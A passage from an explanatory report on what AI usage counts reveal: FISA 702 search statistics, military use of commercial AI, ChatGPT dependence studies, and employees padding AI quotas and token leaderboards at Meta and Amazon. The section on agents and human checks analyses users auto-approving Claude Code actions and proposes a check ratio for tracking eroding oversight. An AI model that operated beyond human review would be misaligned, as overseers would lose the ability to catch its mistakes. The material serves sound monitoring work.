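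The gap may also extend beyond this one tool. Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) cites press reports that in March 2026 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme, found a similar tool still in use at the FBI and others at the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA. If so, the 2025 totals are incomplete for all three agencies. The American Prospect (2026) reports that the same ruling allows the surveillance to continue until March 2027 whatever Congress does. The law expired on 12 June, according to McKinney's *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (2026). The ruling is still secret, and the privacy group EPIC sued on 24 November for its release.

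#### How each side reads the totals

The government presents the decline as a success. *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), an official fact sheet, reports a 94 per cent fall from 2022 to 2025 and says 98.9 per cent of the searches that officials reviewed complied with the rules. The year 2022 is a fair, and even modest, starting point because it comes after the Russian investigation and the new default, and its count uses the current rule. The compliance rate covers only searches that the FBI identified as being for Americans, so it leaves out uses of the filter.

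PCLOB also credits the reforms but worries that the FBI now searches too little. Its staff wrote the report when the board had only one of its usual five members, too few for a formal vote. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who says the board is no longer independent.

The Brennan Center article in Just Security replies that the totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown. It also argues that a low total wouldn't settle the argument, because the Constitution requires a judge's approval for each search, so several thousand searches without a warrant would still be several thousand violations. It adds that a real fall in searches would make warrants more practical, since the government used to argue that courts couldn't handle 200,000 applications a year.

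The Brennan Center is right that the exact totals are unknown, but the recorded decline is still informative. Ordinary searches became much rarer, and the number of Americans whose data FBI staff searched by accident almost certainly fell. The figures are much weaker evidence that scope creep has ended, because the count omits the least supervised searches.

### A doubling caused by one report

The same official statistics show an increase that looks alarming but has a simple cause. When the NSA mentions Americans in an intelligence report, it usually hides their identities behind a phrase such as "a named U.S. company". Officials who need to know an identity can ask the NSA to reveal, or "unmask", it. The NSA unmasked 12,873 identities on request in 2024 and 24,487 in 2025, according to ODNI.

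ODNI traces the near doubling in unmaskings to a single report about foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure. A similar report pushed the figure up to 31,330 in 2023. The number of NSA reports that contained hidden identities fell in 2025, from 2,807 to 2,423. Without these details, the increase might have suggested that officials were using unmasking to learn about their opponents, a possibility that makes the practice politically sensitive.

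A count of requests would have been steadier, because one request can cover any number of identities. Requests across all the intelligence agencies rose by 12 per cent, from 12,613 to 14,174, with one agency's figures still missing. An AI operator has the same problem if a single employee uploads 10,000 documents. The operator could report the number of jobs as well as documents, and the share of documents that came from the largest job, to show whether many people had changed what they were doing or one person had submitted an unusually large job.

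### The Israeli military's use of commercial AI

According to internal company data reported by the Associated Press in February 2025, the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times as high in March 2024 as just before the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The data the military stored on Microsoft's servers had also doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes.

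A 200-fold increase is obvious without a statistical test. The company that hosted the service could see it in its own records long before the public did, and it was a good reason to ask what the customer was doing. But an army at war uses more of almost everything, including translation, logistics software and medical records, so the increase alone does not establish scope creep. The ratio also does not show how much the military had used AI before the war.

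The counts could not show whether AI had helped anyone choose a target. The Associated Press learned more about that from people, including an Israeli intelligence officer who described using Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted communications. The military could then check these against its own targeting systems. Those systems were in-house, so Microsoft's usage figures did not cover the most important step. A translated phone call would have added the same amount to the total whether it led to an air strike, ruled one out or was never read.

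The approved scope also changed between the two dates in the comparison, because OpenAI removed a blanket ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. Some uses that the earlier policy would have forbidden may have been permitted by March, and the count does not distinguish these from other uses.

Microsoft said in May 2025 that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. In August the Guardian and two partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, opened another review.

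On 25 September Microsoft said it had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report and had cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Its reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records without looking at the customer's content, and the evidence included how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. The usage figures helped to confirm a violation once reporters had alleged a particular use in a particular place, whereas a much more dramatic total seven months earlier had not led to that result.

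### Private use of ChatGPT

A growing total can also hide a change in what people mainly use a product for. In OpenAI's data on personal ChatGPT accounts, the share of requests that concern work fell from 51.6 to 32.2 per cent while total use kept growing, so private life became the main use.

The number of work-related uses can rise while their share of total use falls, as with searches on Google Trends. Work's share of ChatGPT use fell from 51.6% to 32.2%, but people still brought more work to it if total use grew to more than about 1.6 times its earlier level (51.6 ÷ 32.2).

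OpenAI's 2025 study with academic economists, which used a different set of figures, gives both the shares and the totals.

| Messages per day | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 million | 716 million |
| Private | 238 million | 1,911 million |
| Total | 451 million | 2,627 million |
| Work share | 47% | 27% |

Work messages more than tripled while their share fell by 20 percentage points. Part of that fall could come from OpenAI's data covering only personal accounts. When an employer buys a business plan and its staff move their work there, the work share of personal accounts falls even though nobody has changed what they do. This can't explain the whole fall, because non-work messages rose eightfold. The study also found that the shift came mainly from changes in how existing groups of users behaved, not from new users with different habits.

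Nobody had approved ChatGPT only for work, so this shift was a change of purpose but not scope creep. It still matters to anyone who judged the product's risks by its early use. By 2025, a safety team that had planned for spreadsheets and cover letters would have been responsible for well over a billion non-work messages a day, some about illness or loneliness. If the same shift happened inside a company that had licensed a chatbot strictly for work, it would be a clear case of scope creep, but a manager who judged the licence by its total use would probably call it a success.

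### Declared purposes, checked against samples

The best evidence would be a count split by the purpose users declare, and regular checks of whether they declare it correctly. The hospital could have staff choose between "patient letter" and "other" before each recording. Choosing takes a second or two and lets the hospital publish separate totals without examining what anyone said.

The FBI's experience shows that such labels can be unreliable on their own. Justice Department lawyers found more than 60,000 searches in 2021 that staff had labelled wrongly. Over 90 per cent of these were searches for Americans that staff had not marked as such, according to DOJ OIG. The department also reported that, over three months, the FBI had run no searches for Americans purely to find evidence of crime. The surveillance court said this "strains credulity". The court also doubted the value of letting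 agents pick a ready-made justification from a menu, and the FBI replaced the menu with a box in which they had to write their own.

A random sample can correct the labels. Suppose that in December the hospital's staff label 10,000 recordings as patient letters and 200 as something else, so the declared split looks just as it did in January. A reviewer checks 300 of the supposed letters and finds that 30 are meetings. The estimate is then:

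unapproved use = 200 + (10,000 × 30 ÷ 300) = 1,200

With a sample of that size, the true figure would probably be between about 860 and 1,540. That range is wide, but even its lower end is more than four times the declared figure. This check requires a reviewer to examine 3 per cent of the recordings, and since some contain medical details, the hospital would need to choose someone already allowed to hear them.

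The FBI's newer figures partly follow this design. ODNI publishes how many searches staff declared as crime-only and how many more the Justice Department's lawyers found in samples of other searches. In 2025 the second number was zero. That zero is more convincing than the one the court disbelieved because the lawyers had checked for undeclared searches, although a sample could still miss a small number.

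A sample can include only uses that the system records, so neither the labels nor the reviews would have caught the FBI's filter. The lawyers who found it had no access to the system. They came across it while visiting a field office, where they sometimes watched agents at work. The hospital's reviewer could likewise spend an afternoon in the managers' offices and might learn that the managers also use a transcription feature in their video-call software, which the hospital doesn't count.

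## Whether rising use shows rising dependence

A usage count can double because twice as many people use a system or because each person uses it twice as much. Neither change makes anyone dependent. A bookkeeper who sends a model 300 invoices every month may also become dependent on it while her count stays the same.

Suppose she got 90 in every 100 right before she had the model and gets 96 right with it. After two years the firm takes the model away. If she gets 90 right again, she has lost a useful tool but is no worse off than before. If she gets only 84 right, she has become dependent. Two subtractions separate the cases:

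loss on withdrawal = performance with the system − performance without it now

dependence = performance before the system − performance without it now

In the bad case the loss is 12 and the dependence is 6, while in the harmless case the loss is 6 and the dependence is 0. To calculate dependence, the firm needs a measurement from before the system arrived, which it can't collect later.

An organisation can also become dependent on an AI system without anyone losing their skills. If a firm halved its complaints staff after introducing a chatbot, and the chatbot then failed, the remaining staff could not handle as many complaints as the firm did before.

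### The nearest measures

Messages per user is the total number of messages divided by the number of users. It removes the effect of a growing user base, but it rises just as much when people find a tool handy as when they can't manage without it.

The ratio of daily to monthly users measures how often people use a tool on average, but it doesn't show how many have a daily habit. If a tool has 1,000 users in a 30-day month and 300 on an average day, the ratio is 30 per cent. It would be the same whether all 1,000 people used the tool on nine days or 276 used it every day and 724 tried it once.

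The share of tasks with no fallback is a closer measure of dependence. It is the proportion of tasks done with the system that nobody could complete to an acceptable standard without it. An operator can't get it from usage records and has to ask people or test them. The change in output during an outage is a more direct measure, because it covers work done while the system is missing. But it usually gives the loss on withdrawal, because it compares output with the week before the outage rather than the time before the system was introduced.

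METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found something like the no-fallback share by accident. In an experiment that began in August 2025, 57 experienced programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, then did each one with or without AI, by random assignment. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they were leaving some tasks off their lists because they didn't want to do them without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

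Walking across a city is still possible, though, so these programmers were describing a preference rather than an inability to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to work without it. Programmers' preferences may not show what they would lose without AI, either. In METR's previous experiment, in early 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, so the programmers would on average have saved time by giving it up. When ten of them took part again, their tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, but the margin of error ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because the programmers withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

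### The OpenAI and MIT trial

People can rely on a chatbot for company as well as for work. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a way of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a choice of topic (personal, impersonal or free). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people and emotional dependence, meaning distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

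People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable at the end of the month, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. These links were weak compared with the influence of the starting scores. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, a participant who started one point higher than another finished about 0.88 points higher on average.

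The trial randomised the kind of chatbot but not the time people spent with it, so heavy use could be an effect of loneliness as well as a cause. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might feel lonelier and also chat more, and researchers couldn't tell why from that person's score before the break-up. Loneliness and use could also increase each other, if a lonely person turns to the chatbot, sees less of their friends and becomes lonelier. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish causation. They also had no group without a chatbot, so they can't tell whether the slight average fall in loneliness over the month came from ChatGPT or from something else, such as the time of year.

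Time spent was also a poor guide to which version of the chatbot carried more risk. An operator who ranked the versions by minutes would have worried about the engaging voice first, because people used it for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text. But among people who spent the same time, those with the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than those who typed, although this difference shrank with heavy use.

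OpenAI would have seen no warning in these people's total usage. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, close to the minimum the researchers had asked for, and it barely changed over the four weeks. A count for each person would have identified the heavy users, whose averages reached almost 28 minutes a day, but it would not have shown whether they were lonely before they started. The trial measured how dependent people felt, but not how losing the chatbot would affect them, because nobody took it away.

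### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns, and access returned at the end of the month. Economists have used the ban as a natural experiment, an event that takes something away from one group of people for reasons unrelated to their work. They compare the change in Italy with the change in similar countries:

effect = (Italy during − Italy before) − (others during − others before)

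Suppose Italian programmers went from 50 contributions a week to 48 while French programmers went from 50 to 51. Assuming the Italians would also have reached 51 without the ban, its estimated effect is a drop of 3 contributions a week, or about 6 per cent.

Findings on whether rising use shows rising dependence have varied with the data and the period studied. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They found that Italian users' software releases fell by about half for two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. Releases are rare, however, and broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

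A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their earlier analysis with one of more than 36,000 users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It found that less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ChatGPT ban, while experienced ones did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. Beginners probably did better because ChatGPT made many mistakes in 2023 and they were slow to notice them. In one test the paper cites, 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time.

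Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks afterwards. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 per cent, and beginners benefited most from having it. Kreitmeir and Raschky had compared only four working days on each side of the ban. The longer period is better for studying dependence, because a programmer may need weeks to run into a problem she can't solve alone. But it also leaves more time for something else to change in one country and not the others.

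Even if the 6.4 per cent figure were reliable, it would measure only the loss when ChatGPT was withdrawn. The data begin about two months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the ban may simply have returned Italian programmers to where they had been before the release.

Bonabi and colleagues also found that programmers took up new programming languages 8.4 per cent less during the ban, and they conclude that ChatGPT helps people acquire skills. That is plausible, but some programmers may have been able to write in a new language only with ChatGPT's help, and the drop would then be a sign of dependence. Testing how well they wrote in those languages without ChatGPT would distinguish the two explanations.

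The ban affected financial analysts as well as programmers. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. News about those companies can't easily explain the difference, since both groups were following them.

When Italy banned ChatGPT, OpenAI's count of Italian users would have collapsed on 1 April and jumped back four weeks later. The drop would have overstated the fall in use, because Kreitmeir and Raschky found signs that Italians were getting round the ban with tools that make a user appear to be in another country. The count before the ban would not have helped predict who would suffer from it, since a beginner whom ChatGPT slowed down could send as many messages as an expert whom it helped.

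### Outages

ChatGPT outages offer shorter tests of dependence. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that people traded fewer shares while ChatGPT was down, especially in companies that had just released news. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, put the fall at about 6 per cent of normal volume on the New York Stock Exchange across eight major outages in 2023. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, which covered only private investors and used five-minute intervals, found a fall of 5.6 per cent.

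These drops are good evidence that investors were using ChatGPT to decide on trades, which nobody could have learned from OpenAI's total. They are weaker evidence of harm, because an investor who waits an hour for ChatGPT to come back may lose nothing by postponing a trade, and some of the missing trades may have been bad ones.

An outage at one AI provider can understate dependence on AI in general. Cheng told Lee that large financial institutions usually have several AI tools, so the failure of one needn't stop them. The provider's usage count would then fall during the outage and its rivals' counts would rise, but the institution's dependence on AI would not show until all its tools failed at once.

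The measured effects of ChatGPT's ban and outages are mostly around 6 per cent, much smaller than anecdotes tend to suggest. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* reports a start-up founder's claim that productivity in Silicon Valley dropped by 90 per cent when Claude failed briefly on 24 February 2026. But the measurements date from 2023, when people had used such tools for less than a year and for simpler work, so an outage today could have a considerably larger effect.

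### Doctors' unaided detection rates

Unlike the ban and outage studies, a study of colonoscopies includes a measurement from before the AI was introduced. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. After that, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of the 648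 examinations they did without AI (22.4 per cent). By the formula at the start of this section, the dependence is 6 percentage points.

A Norwegian trial did not find such a fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

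| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Even with AI, the Polish doctors found adenomas less often than they had before they started using it, although chance could explain that difference. Perhaps their skills had declined so much that the software couldn't make up for it. But something else may have lowered the detection rates both with and without AI. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many examinations as before. The doctors may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age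 and sex, but they couldn't adjust for haste because they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The experienced Norwegians had also gained no measurable benefit from the software, so they may never have relied on it. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the margin of error for the experienced Norwegians allows for a fall of up to about five points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skills only in the Polish study. This evidence justifies testing for the problem elsewhere, but it isn't enough to assume that the problem is common.

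The hospitals could not have learned from a count of AI-assisted examinations whether doctors' unaided skills fell, rose or stayed the same, because the count did not depend on those skills. In Poland, the software was switched on according to a timetable and ran in 734 of the 1,382 examinations after its introduction. In Norway, doctors used it when the trial's plan required it.

### Agents and human checks

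People can hand agents the supervision as well as the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. An average would not have shown this growth, because new users with short tasks kept joining.

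By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to approve all actions automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with 750 did it in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong.

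An operator could follow this change with a ratio:

check ratio = human checks ÷ agent actions

Suppose a team's agent takes 1,000 actions a week and people approve or correct 400 of them. Three months later it still takes 1,000 actions, but people check only 100, so the share they check has fallen from 40 to 10 per cent. That share may be an earlier warning sign than the number of actions, because people can stop checking before they hand over any more work. Once they stop, they get less practice at spotting mistakes and know less about how the work was done, which would make it harder to take the work back. The number of actions may grow only later, when the agent no longer has to wait for anyone.

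That order of events is plausible but unproven, because Anthropic didn't test how well its users could work without the agent. The ratio can also fall because the agent makes fewer mistakes and users reasonably check it less. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The ratio of checks to actions also depends on how the agent divides a job. If it takes 40 small actions instead of 10 and the user still checks the result once, the ratio drops from 10 to 2.5 per cent with no change in supervision. Counting checks per finished job would avoid this problem. An operator should also record how often a check leads to a correction, because someone who clicks "approve" 400 times without reading has a high ratio but isn't supervising the agent.

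The ratio is most useful when the operator splits it by the difficulty of the work. Anthropic estimated that people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of the actions its business customers' agents took on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex work takes many steps, so approving each one is tedious, but people would also find this work the hardest to take back from the agents. These estimates may miss checks that customers run in their own software.

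### The case for ordinary adoption

Use has probably grown mostly because the tools are useful and more people have them, rather than because people have come to depend on them. *AI in the Enterprise* describes Microsoft's office assistant as an everyday helper with writing, looking things up and analysis. Almost a quarter of its use is editing text, which most office workers could do themselves. The paper also cites a Gallup poll in which the share of American employees who used AI at work at least a few times a year doubled in two years to 40 per cent, while only 8 per cent used it daily. Someone who uses a chatbot a few times a year adds to the number of users but can hardly depend on it.

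Heavy use needn't mean dependence either. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, half a normal working week. Many people spend longer with a spreadsheet or an email program, and few employers consider that a warning sign. Some heavy use isn't voluntary, since an employer's usage targets can raise the count among staff who would happily do without the tool.

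There is also evidence that heavy use can have only modest effects on what people finally produce. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that large gains on individual programming tasks only partly carried through to finished software, because people still had to do other steps. App marketplaces had moderately more new apps but no increase in total app use. If the extra code adds little to the finished product, losing the tool that wrote it may do less harm than the amount of code suggests.

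This argument is right about the count, but it is less reassuring than it seems, because use would also grow if people were losing their skills, as the Polish doctors may have done. The comparison with spreadsheets is also imperfect, because someone who uses a spreadsheet still decides what to calculate, whereas an agent may make such decisions itself. A society can accept dependence on a tool, as it has with calculators, but in that case it kept some protection. Cheng points out that schools still teach arithmetic so that people can notice when a machine has gone wrong.

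### Telling the two apart

An organisation can find out whether its staff depend on an AI system by measuring their work before introducing it, then having them work without it on occasional days and comparing the results. It should choose those days at random so that staff can't save easy jobs for them. To avoid putting patients at risk, a hospital could test staff on recorded examinations whose correct answers it already knows.

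Such tests need many cases. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the bookkeeper's accuracy from 90 to 84 per cent, her firm would have to check about 490 invoices from before she used the model and another 490 that she later did without it. At 300 a month, the second batch would take her about seven weeks. A firm with ten bookkeepers could pool their results and finish in less than a week, but the pooled results would not show whether her own accuracy had fallen.

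Usage counts can contribute something here, if the operator looks at what happens after an outage:

share of work that waited = extra queries afterwards ÷ queries missed

Suppose an assistant that normally receives 1,000 queries an hour fails for two hours, then receives 1,500 more than usual over the following day. This suggests people saved about three quarters of the missed work until it returned. No extra queries would suggest that they found another way to do the work or dropped it. A high share of saved work doesn't prove dependence, because waiting two hours may have been easier than doing the job by hand. But if the share rises from one outage to the next, the operator has a reason to ask people what they did in the meantime. Those people could also keep diaries, as in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a study of knowledge workers who had to go without language models.

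If the bookkeeper still gets 90 invoices in 100 right on her own, the firm can let her use of the AI system grow without worrying about her skills. If she gets 84, it can give her regular practice, or accept the dependence and pay for a second supplier in case the first fails.

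## How usage counts are gamed

People start to distort a usage count once something they care about depends on it. If an employer rewards staff for using AI, some will pad the count with use they don't need. If a high count leads to an investigation or a bill, people have a reason to keep it low. They can spread their use over several accounts, label it as something else, or move it to a channel that nobody counts, such as the FBI's search filter until 2025. They can also fit more work into each use. A housing officer who doesn't want to stand out could paste ten tenants' details into one prompt and ask for ten eviction letters, which the council would count as one query.

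### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Goodhart's law is better known in a shorter form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from the goal it is meant to track.

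The regressional variant of Goodhart's law can occur without anyone cheating. Measures are inexact, so some of the people with the highest scores were just lucky. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose a firm uses token counts to find its most productive programmers, and half the variation in the counts comes from useful work and half from luck, such as an agent taking a wasteful route. If both follow a bell curve, a programmer 40 million tokens above average will typically have done only 20 million tokens' worth of extra useful work.

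The damage can be worse if luck produces extreme errors more often than a bell curve predicts. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme merit, people with higher scores at the very top of the ranking can have less merit. Token counts may be like this, because one run of an agent can use 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem.

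In the extremal variant, a pattern that holds in the normal range fails outside it. A programmer who uses 20 million tokens a month may well get more done than one who uses 10 million, but it doesn't follow that someone who uses 200 billion gets even more done.

In the causal variant, the organisation breaks the link between the measure and what it is meant to track by acting on the measure. Suppose one team needs 50 million tokens a month and another needs 500 million, and their employer caps both at 40 million. Both teams will use 40 million, and the employer can no longer tell from the counts which team needs more.

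In the adversarial variant, other people break the link because their goals differ from the organisation's. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Staff who pad their AI use do much the same. A criminal who spreads requests over many accounts also belongs here, although nobody offered him a reward and he only needs to know that the provider watches for busy accounts.

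### An AI quota at a medical-device company

The best evidence on padding comes from a Chinese medical-device company that made staff use its AI assistant. In *When Less Is More*, a University of Hong Kong study, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) had the text and time of every query, so they could examine how staff used the assistant as well as how often.

The company opened the assistant in March 2025 to about 5,000 employees outside production, who could use it to look up product documents, customer records and regulations. By the end of the month only 14.8 per cent had tried it. The chief executive's office then ordered everyone to send at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target got a warning, and those who kept missing it got a 200-yuan fine, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay.

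By the end of June, 59.1 per cent had tried the assistant, but most users stopped once they had met the target. They also left many of their queries until the deadline, with each of the last workdays of the month accounting for 7 to 8 per cent of that month's queries, compared with about 3 per cent for a day in the first half. Gong and colleagues classed 31 per cent of queries as repeated or off-task, using a language model to judge whether each query concerned the employee's work and a text comparison to find exact repeats.

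Employees complained that the quota took too much time, and in July headquarters lowered it to 100 without first looking at what people had been asking. The table covers employees who used the assistant at least once in a given month.

| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Users exactly on the target | 12% | 11% |
| Users more than a tenth above the target | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

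#### The staggered switch

The staff were also getting used to the assistant, so a simple comparison of the months before and after July could mislead. Gong and colleagues got a better comparison because branches adopted the lower target at different times. Headquarters had announced it in a memo, which some branches treated as an order and others as a guideline. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July, eight more switched by December, and 15 enforced the old target for the rest of the year.

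The researchers could therefore compare employees under the two targets in the same month. They used the same double subtraction as the studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban, but their comparison group was branches that hadn't yet switched rather than other countries.

By this estimate, the lower target cut use by 28.7 queries per employee per month, or 30 per cent. Repeated or off-task queries fell by 26.0, about 90 per cent of the drop. The remaining work queries fell by 2.7, which could easily be chance, and the number with the top score for relevance to the employee's job rose by 11.5. Among the 500 or so sales employees whose results Gong and colleagues could track, monthly sales rose by 7 per cent.

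#### How far to trust the estimates

The fall in padding held up in every check, but it is less certain that useful work was unaffected. The margin of error for the change in work queries runs from a loss of 14 per employee to a gain of 7. When Gong and colleagues allowed each branch its own underlying trend, padding accounted for 73 per cent of the overall fall instead of 90.

The rise in sales is harder to explain. Gong and colleagues suggest that staff wasted less time on the quota, used the assistant for better things, or had less catching up to do at the end of the month. But in their data each padded query is associated with about 0.025 per cent lower sales, so 28 fewer would explain a rise of only 0.7 per cent, a tenth of the estimate. The sales data come from eight branches, and the margin of error around the estimate runs from about 1 to 15 per cent. The branches that followed the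 memo may also have changed something else at the same time, although sales had moved in parallel before the switch.

The branches also didn't switch at random, though those that switched resembled the others in staff and earlier use. Because the first quota began everywhere at once, Gong and colleagues can't establish how much of the rise in first use the quota caused. They also couldn't see whether anyone used the assistant's answers.

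The true share of padding could be higher than 31 per cent. The comparison caught only exact repeats, so an employee could avoid detection by changing one word, and a sensible question counted as work even if nobody needed the answer. The share could also be lower, because some of the off-task queries may have been real private use.

An operator could have noticed the gaming from query counts and timestamps alone, since they show the cluster of users at exactly 200 and the rush before the deadline. But she couldn't have worked out its extent from them, because the share of users exactly on the target hardly changed after July, while the share of padded queries fell by almost half.

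### Token leaderboards

Competition can lead people to pad their usage even without a quota. A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which covered more than 85,000 staff and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average, which works out to more than 100,000 tokens a second over the 30 days.

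Whatever token counts may show about ordinary users, no one can closely direct that much activity, so the extremal variant applies at that level. The adversarial variant was probably at work too. Meta engineers told *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work and that many developers ran agents for little or no result. The leaderboard came down two days after *The Information* reported on it. Meta says the employee who built it decided to remove it.

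By then the practice was called tokenmaxxing, and some people did it out of fear. A Microsoft engineer told Gergely that they padded their count to avoid seeming to use too little AI. They asked the AI about things the documentation already explained, and had it build features they meant to throw away. At Salesforce, one tool showed developers a minimum expected spend, then $170 a month across two coding products, and another showed what each colleague had spent. Many developers aimed to spend slightly more than the average. If everyone spent 5 per cent more than the previous month's average, spending would double in just over 14 months, even if nobody did any more useful work.

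#### Amazon

Amazon set a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week. Its internal leaderboard, Kirorank, scored staff on their activity on Kiro, its AI platform for developers. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that employees were running agents on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon had told staff their token counts wouldn't affect performance reviews, but that several worried managers were watching anyway. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers told them they weren't using AI enough.

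Amazon closed the leaderboard on 29 May. It told staff that the board had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI, but employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. The company told Fortune (2026) that the board was a beta version that only some employees used. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, acknowledged to staff that padding had pushed up costs, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. These explanations are compatible, since a leaderboard can get people to try a tool and later lead them to pad their usage, which raises costs.

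On 27 October Amazon published new guidance for its engineers. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, calls token use and adoption rates "deeply flawed" measures that could do harm as targets. But he adds that they correlate well with the results that matter, and the guidance allows engineers to use them, with care, when thinking about their careers. Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026) notes that the memo doesn't say whether formal reviews or promotions take them into account.

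The correlation may be real, but under Goodhart's law a correlation tends to weaken when people have a reason to manipulate one of the variables. An engineer who reads that token counts are flawed but relevant to a career still has a reason to inflate them. Another part of the guidance deals with the problem better. Engineers are also invited to report where AI doesn't help them, which is described as "a finding, not a failing" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). Engineers who can safely admit to using little AI have less reason to inflate their usage.

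#### From targets to caps

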